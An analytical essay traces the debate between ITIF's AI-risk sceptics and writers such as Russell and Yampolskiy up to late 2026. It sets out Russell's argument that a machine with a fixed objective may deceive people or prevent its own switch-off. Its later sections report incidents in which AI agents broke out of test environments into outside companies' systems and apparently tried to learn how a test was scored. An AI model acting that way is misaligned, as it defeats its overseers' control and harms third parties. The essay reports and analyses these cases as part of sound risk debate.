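Russell uses the history of nuclear power to answer the objection that people who discuss AI's risks ignore its benefits. After the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, several countries abandoned nuclear power or announced plans to do so. Since 1990, he writes, the world has commissioned new plants at about a tenth of the rate before Chernobyl. An industry that fails to manage its risks may therefore lose its benefits as well, so people who warn about those risks are helping the industry.

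A comparison of building rates before and after Chernobyl cannot separate the effect of the accidents from other influences, such as the cost of new plants. The example also partly supports Atkinson. Italy, Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland all turned away from nuclear power, though none of the three accidents happened there. Fear can evidently shut down a technology in countries where it has not failed, and Atkinson worried that this would happen to AI. But he expected warnings to cause the fear, and in Russell's example it took accidents.

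On this point Russell is closer to Atkinson than the tone of the chapter suggests. In 2016 he met advisers to David Cameron, the British prime minister. The advisers worried that the AI debate was starting to resemble Europe's debate over genetically modified crops, which they thought had led to premature and overly restrictive rules. Russell writes that their concerns "had some validity". He blames tribalism on both sides of such debates. Supporters of a technology hide its risks and call their critics Luddites, opponents insist that the risks can't be overcome, and each side treats a member who concedes anything as a traitor.

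Russell also leaves some opponents unnamed. He collects the arguments he thinks worst under "Instantly regrettable remarks" and says he will not name the well-known AI researchers who made them. One of these arguments is that nobody worries about proving horses safe, so nobody needs to prove AI safe. Brooks (2017) had used much the same comparison in an essay on mistaken predictions about AI. Brooks also quoted an opponent anonymously, "as an act of generosity", before calling the man's idea "just plain dumb".

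In the paper clip thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible converts everything within reach into them. Brooks, who had advised Atkinson on the 2016 report, replied that no such program could ever exist, because a program clever enough to "subvert human society" to achieve a goal people had set would also understand the problems it was causing them.

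Russell replies that a machine might understand people perfectly well and carry on. He bases this on what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. If the objective counts only paper clips, the machine can accurately predict that felling a forest will upset everyone, but that prediction will not lower its score. People's distress affects its choices only if they might interfere, in which case deceiving them or preventing them from switching it off can help it meet the objective. While machines were stupid and limited in scope, people who chose a bad objective could usually stop the machine and try again.

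Russell wins the argument about understanding. But Brooks also made an engineering claim, that "in any version of the real world" nobody would get as far as building such a program. Russell calls the behaviour "inevitable, given the way Brooks defines the issue", but that definition assumes a machine whose best plan harms people, and whether developers would build one is a separate question. Yampolskiy quotes a 2013 version of the engineering argument by Alexander Kruel, who wrote that each generation of AI has to be better than rival products at doing what people mean, or it will not survive research and the market. This improves on Atkinson's appeal to the marketplace because it describes how the market would produce safety. Yampolskiy replies that being better than rivals does not make a product perfect, and that almost all existing software is evidence of poor quality control. He is right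 that competition leaves errors in place, and those errors matter far more in a machine that resists correction.

### How large is the risk?

At the end of the chapter Russell writes that the sceptics have failed to explain why superintelligent systems "will necessarily remain under human control", and have "not even tried" to explain why nobody will ever develop them. The second charge is wrong on his own evidence, because twenty pages earlier he mentions philosophers who had revived old arguments that machine intelligence is impossible. The charge about control is correct, and it is enough to defeat Atkinson's flat assurance. But "necessarily" is a very high standard, since no engineer can show that a bridge will necessarily stand, and people still sensibly cross bridges. Without a guarantee, the chance of losing control is above zero, and how much precaution is justified depends on how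 large that chance is.

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, whom Russell quotes with approval in the chapter, praises Russell's thorough rebuttal of the sceptics but observes that he is defending "a much weaker proposition" than Bostrom's. Russell's claim is roughly that AI will at some point become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and that maybe we should worry. Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher who supports the growth of AI safety work, went further in an interview advertised by his institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He thought people had scrutinised the classic arguments, Bostrom's included, too little given the money and careers those arguments had attracted. He argued, for instance, that conflicting goals don't have to end in destruction, since countries have them all the time.

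Russell's positive case for a serious risk rests on the standard model, in which developers give machines fixed objectives. If they keep doing so as machines become more capable, and nobody can write down everything people care about, we should expect a bad outcome by default. In the magazine version of the chapter, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he calls the model "simply bad engineering". Bayesian Investor doubts that it is so standard, because no consensus of experts promotes it and people seem to use it mainly as a simple way of thinking about goals in the abstract. The further real systems depart from the model, the less we can infer from Russell's argument about how they will behave.

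Russell proposes building machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it sees a 60 percent chance that a plan is worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 percent chance that the plan is worth minus 10. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average. If the owner can tell whether the plan is bad and switches the machine off when it is, the average rises to 6.

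- If it acts without asking, the average result is 6 minus 4, or 2 points.
- If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
- If it lets the owner decide, and the owner stops only bad plans, the average is 6.

A machine that is certain the plan is good expects 10 points whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by deferring. Deferring also helps less if the owner often stops good plans or approves bad ones.

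Making this work in practice is much harder. As Slate Star Codex explains, a machine that starts with too narrow a range of possible preferences can never learn the true ones, while a machine that considers every possibility never learns anything general. Bayesian Investor gave the approach a 5 or 10 percent chance of being a good solution, partly because nobody knew how to encode such an objective and less safe methods might be easier. Russell repeated the proposal in a later essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. According to Air Mail's *The View from Here*, "no one much listened". This is awkward for Atkinson, because his premise about control requires developers to choose the safer design even when an easier one is available.

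### Other replies

Few people seem to have answered the June 2016 report directly, although other sceptics of the time received detailed replies. Oren Etzioni wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that September that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat, and Russell and Allan Dafoe responded in the same magazine six weeks later. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) addresses a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. It answers the charge that arguments for AI safety rely on shifting definitions by saying that the substance hardly changes if we drop phrases like "general intelligence".

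Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, comes closest to a reply in his 2021 survey. He opens with a long list of insults and dismissals that sceptics have used, including "fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance" from Atkinson's report and "luddite" from ITIF's award announcement. He then sorts the sceptics' arguments into six categories and answers most of them in a sentence or two. He answers the claim that AI can be just a tool, which was Atkinson's point about shovels, by saying that the line between a tool and an independent agent is fuzzy and will shift as the tool gains abilities.

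Russell says less about the arguments that mattered most to Atkinson. He lists the fear that talk of risk will cost research its funding as a biased objection, under "Keep it Quiet", but does not rebut it. He leaves two other arguments for future work. One, very close to Atkinson's premise about control, is that big companies would never release a dangerous product because it would hurt their reputation or profits. The other, very close to Atkinson's joke about the sandwich, is that robots that cannot do some basic thing cannot be dangerous.

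Yampolskiy compares denial of AI risk to denial of climate change and defines such denial as doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus. Yet he writes that most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical, which is why the field of AI safety began outside universities. A consensus among safety researchers is weaker evidence than one among climate scientists, because people who doubt the risk are unlikely to take up safety research. He concedes that "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligence, since nobody can test a system that does not exist.

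He also draws on two 2018 papers by Seth Baum, *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* and *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*. Baum distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims at the truth, from politicised scepticism, which has other motives, and asks everyone in the debate to put analysis before conclusions. ITIF's scepticism is an obvious candidate for the politicised kind, because ITIF starts from the principle that innovation is almost always good. But Baum's request also applies to safety researchers, and Yampolskiy acknowledges that he would benefit if his field flourished.

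The survey gives Atkinson some support on tone. Yampolskiy relays research-based advice for introducing the public to AI risk, which includes avoiding "overly vivid or grave disaster scenarios" and, in most cases, science fiction. But the same research found that most ways of communicating the risk are effective and do not backfire. This is evidence against Atkinson's assumption that raising the subject does more harm than good, though the research concerned general audiences and does not show whether alarm would scare off the people who fund AI.

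## ITIF's later case and how its early claims stand in December 2026

*Don't Fear AI* (Atkinson 2019), an essay for the European Investment Bank, was mostly about jobs. It mentioned human-level AI only to say that, "at least for the near future", it would exist in Hollywood scripts and not in Silicon Valley labs. This claim was more modest and easier to defend than Atkinson's 2016 view that human-level AI was unlikely ever to exist. He kept the rest of his position, arguing that chips were improving more slowly, that a "neo-Luddite backlash" threatened progress, and that governments should follow the innovation principle, though he now added that they could leave risks to market forces.

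### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton signed it, and so did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who led the companies building the most advanced AI.

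ITIF was already campaigning against restrictions on AI. In March 2023, its *The Sky Is Not Falling* responded to a call for a six-month pause in AI development by urging faster development. In May 2023, its *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”* advised lawmakers to "hit pause" on new laws aimed at generative AI until the panic had passed.

David Moschella, a senior fellow at ITIF, replied to the extinction statement two weeks after it appeared, in *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023). He rejected its comparisons of AI to pandemics and nuclear war, writing that people want to contain or eradicate a virus but want to use AI, and that AI is not primarily a military technology. He preferred a comparison with climate change, whose risks build up over decades and have led to gradual changes in business and society. He divided the fear of AI into twelve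 separate fears and argued that each looks more manageable by itself. He predicted that superhuman general intelligence would not arrive "for a very long time, if ever", which would give people plenty of time to prepare, and he called machines turning against people "the stuff of science fiction".

Moschella's climate comparison is odd, because greenhouse gases kept accumulating throughout those decades of gradual response. Dividing up the fears works well for deepfakes and biased software but badly for the last of the twelve. People have plenty of time to secure control only if Moschella is right about the date, and he gave no evidence for it. His complaint about the signatories was fairer. He had listened to their interviews to learn what they saw that he did not, but heard a lot about student essays and deepfakes.

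### ITIF before the Senate

That autumn the Senate held AI Insight Forums, and ITIF took part in at least two. Atkinson (2023) spoke at the one on jobs. He told senators that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, "are just software" and that expecting human-level AI soon was "techno-panic". He repeated a comparison by Rodney Brooks, his adviser in 2016, who had likened such expectations to seeing a better car engine and concluding that warp drives were near. Atkinson also listed jobs that AI could not do, such as laying carpet, fighting fires and repairing plumbing. Most of these jobs involve physical work, so the list is better evidence about the limits of robots than about the limits of machine intelligence.

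Five weeks later his colleague Hodan Omaar conceded far more at the forum on "doomsday scenarios". Her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (Omaar, 2023) described three ways advanced AI might cause an existential catastrophe: developers could build a system that behaves in unintended ways, a rogue state or terrorist group could misuse one, or AI could upset the balance between nuclear powers by locating a rival's retaliatory forces. Omaar disliked phrases such as "God-like AI" and recalled the unfounded fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole. In 2015 ITIF had said that the remoteness of human-level AI "should not be debatable", but Omaar acknowledged that experts disagreed about it and that policymakers could not tell who was right. She concluded that policymakers therefore had to "contend with the potential risks".

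Omaar proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of human-level AI, develop tests for it, and plan whom to alert if somebody built it. Companies would take part voluntarily. This would be better than waiting for the news, but an alert issued after human-level AI had been built would leave no time for safety research that, as Russell had argued, might take decades.

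At the same forum, Russell asked for the reverse of the innovation principle. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) wanted developers to show regulators that a system was safe before releasing it, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. He suggested starting with a few "red lines", such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers, and regulators would remove any system that crossed one from the market. He also changed part of his diagnosis. His book had blamed fixed objectives that people specify badly, but language models learn by imitating human text, and he now warned that "we don't even know what their objectives are", which he thought was worse. His argument from the standard model therefore no longer described the leading systems directly.

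Atkinson made no similar concession after Omaar's. He expanded his five myths to forty in *Technology Fears and Scapegoats* (2024), a book listed on his ITIF profile page, *Robert D. Atkinson*.

### Castro's case in 2026

Daniel Castro, who opened the 2015 panel, is now ITIF's president, and Atkinson is a senior fellow (ITIF, *Artificial Intelligence*). In a 2025 op-ed for The Dispatch, *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, Castro argued that proposals for a ban rested on "speculation, not evidence" and that a ban would damage science, the economy and national security. He preferred incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems.

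He gave his reasons at greater length in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, published on 16 September 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, ITIF's data-policy centre. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

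Castro replied that no such figure has an empirical basis. No AI has ever driven its makers extinct, so there is no record for calculating a rate, and there is no model for converting today's capabilities into a probability of extinction. He is right that Hubinger's number is a personal judgement, and policymakers should not treat it as a measurement. But the lack of a record undermines low estimates just as much, and Castro needs a low estimate to dismiss the case for slowing down.

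He argues for a low estimate because extinction requires a long chain of events. An AI must become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, and gain autonomy and resources. People must then fail to detect or contain it, and it must overcome every remaining obstacle. If, to use invented numbers, each of these five steps had a 20 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole chain would have a chance of about 1 in 3,000. At 60 percent a step, the chance would be about 8 percent, close to Hubinger's figure. A long chain therefore doesn't establish a low risk without estimates for the steps. The first step also makes several of the later ones more likely, since a vastly more capable machine would be better at gaining resources and avoiding detection.

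Castro also pointed to predicted disasters that never happened, including a black hole created by the collider and "grey goo", a scenario in which self-copying nanomachines consume the world. The collider is a poor parallel because physicists had direct evidence of its safety from cosmic rays, which had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. Nobody has comparable evidence that superintelligence would be safe.

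Castro was more persuasive about the relation between capability and safety. A more capable system can do more harm, but it may also be better at following constraints and recognising dangerous actions. Researchers can use it to find vulnerabilities and test safeguards, so holding AI back would also hold back some of the tools for controlling it. This favours speed only if the tools arrive before the dangers they are meant to address, and Castro did not show that they would. He also noted that self-driving cars still need carefully defined conditions and that household robots remain limited, but he allowed that superintelligence might be possible and not far off.

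This is a considerable change from 2016. Castro wanted serious investment in testing, containment, monitoring and alignment research. He also accepted that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had evaded restrictions and acted in ways their developers did not expect. But he described these cases as happening "in controlled environments", which was out of date because agents had by then broken out of such environments and into the systems of outside companies.

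Those break-ins were the main reason a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, sent a letter to Senate leaders the same day. The signatories asked for binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026). Castro had endorsed audits too, but the larger disagreement is over who sets the rules. The Center for Data Innovation's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments* (2023) had praised companies' voluntary commitments as a way to oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, "without hindering innovation".

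ITIF has since turned to the details of legislation. In August 2026, Michelle Lopes Maldonado argued in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the legal definition of a frontier model should change as the technology does. She wrote that too broad a definition would burden relatively benign models.

Atkinson now writes mostly about competition with China, the subject of eight of the ten recent pieces in ITIF's *Publications*. In April he told a House committee that American leadership in AI was "by no means assured" (*Comments to the House Oversight Committee Regarding Artificial Intelligence and American Power*, 2026). In October he argued that human brains react to uncertainty with fear before they reason about it. They would react the same way to a real danger, so no one can judge from this reaction whether AI is dangerous.

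### Timing and computing power

ITIF said in 2015 that fully autonomous machines were "more like a century than a decade" away. Eleven years later, many forecasters expect something close to them much sooner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. A major reason for the change was progress in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

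Others expect a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Even 2040 is 25 years after ITIF's statement, much closer to a decade than to a century. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants governments to delay superintelligence until 2040, the same year as Erdil's median.

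Forecasts can be wrong, and ITIF's century has not yet run out. What has failed is the claim that the date was beyond debate.

Atkinson was more accurate about machines that move around in the physical world. In 2019 he predicted that safe, fully autonomous cars affordable for most consumers were at least 15 years away. Waymo's driverless taxis now give more than half a million rides a week, but California barred them from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). His joke about the sandwich reads oddly now, because AI reached the hardest problems in mathematics while household robots were still limited.

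Brooks's warning that people mistake performance for competence also still has some force. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to answer each question and its close variants correctly on every try. Such uneven reliability is a reason to doubt that a model can replace a worker, but it is much less reassuring about safety, because an occasional failure may be enough to cause harm.

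In his 2019 remarks on chips, Atkinson described Moore's law as a doubling of computing power every 18 to 24 months and said it had already slowed. Epoch AI (October 2026), a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The two claims are compatible because Moore's law concerns improvement in the chips themselves, while Epoch AI's total also rises when companies buy more chips, and they bought many more.

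The same thing had happened earlier with individual projects. In his Senate statement Russell cited an estimate that the computing budgets of the largest machine-learning projects had grown 100-million-fold since 2012. Doubling every 18 to 24 months would have multiplied them by roughly 45 to 160 over those 11 years. Epoch AI estimates that growth was about sixfold in 2023. It has slowed lately but is still faster than Moore's law ever was.

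### Funding and restrictions

Atkinson had warned in 2015 that talk of doomsday could dry up research funds. Russell and Tegmark's best counterexample at the time was the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI. In the first three months of 2023, by the same estimate that Russell cited, eight organisations raised $20 billion to build human-level AI. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. These figures measure different kinds of funding, but funding did not dry up by any of them.

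The boom cannot show what investors would have done without the warnings. The warnings might even have attracted money, since saying that AI could overpower humanity implies that it will be extraordinarily powerful. Atkinson could now attribute any downturn to overpromising rather than to the warnings. In *Are We in the Middle of an AI Boom or Bubble*, Atkinson (2026) expects AI to follow the usual "hype cycle", in which inflated expectations lead to disappointment and then to steady growth.

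His fear of government restrictions has held up better. Castro cites a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk have all supported slowing frontier AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of the main Western laboratories have asked the US government to help pace progress. But Congress has passed none of its three major frontier-AI proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026).

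Warnings alone had produced little of this pressure in the decade after the Luddite Award. ARI's coalition based its demand on "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and on whistleblowers. This is closer to Russell's account of nuclear power, where accidents damaged the industry, than to Atkinson's prediction.

### "Largely safe"

Atkinson's most important premise was that people would never build human-level machines "unless they are largely safe". The best recent evidence for it is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. According to Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company did so because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model but held it back, much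 as Atkinson would have expected.

But OpenAI had already built the model, and Atkinson's premise concerned building. This would matter little if testing were harmless.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks of each other, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had joined in. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

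*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's own models entered real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

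Breaking into other computers was one of the red lines Russell proposed to the Senate in 2023. The incidents resemble Bostrom's specification problem much more than the rebellion ITIF described, because the agents were pursuing assigned tasks by means nobody wanted. They are also direct evidence against the assumption that developers can tell beforehand whether a system will stay under control.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The tests required hacking, human error made the access possible in Anthropic's cases, and neither investigation found that the agents aimed to harm people or permanently escape human control. In terms of Castro's chain, the agents gained access they should not have had and people failed to contain them at first, but they were far from overcoming every obstacle people could put in their way. The damage was also the kind companies can repair,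 and the innovation principle works tolerably well for such damage.

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to restrict future models to internal use, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The employees' anonymous doubts do not measure the risk, but they come from inside the firms that Atkinson expected to build only safe machines.

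### A scepticism that accepts rapid progress

Skeptics of superintelligence no longer have to argue that progress is slow. In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI could transform society and still be "normal", as electricity and the internet were, and objected to treating it as a separate species. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan developed this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check, such as proofs, and open-ended tasks.

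Kapoor and his co-authors agree with Atkinson that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. Atkinson argued in 2019 that technological transformations take at least thirty years, citing the push-button lift, which dates from 1923 but did not eliminate most American lift operators' jobs until 1990. He also claimed that the technology itself was advancing slowly. Kapoor and his co-authors do not rely on that claim, so the results in mathematics weaken their view far less than his.

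They also differ from Atkinson on policy. He wanted governments to wait for risks to appear, whereas they call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience to AI the most neglected defence. A weakness in their position is that slow adoption offers little protection from a system that its developers are still testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need any business to adopt them first. Resilience offers more protection, because the damage an escaped agent can do depends partly on how well outsiders have secured their own systems.
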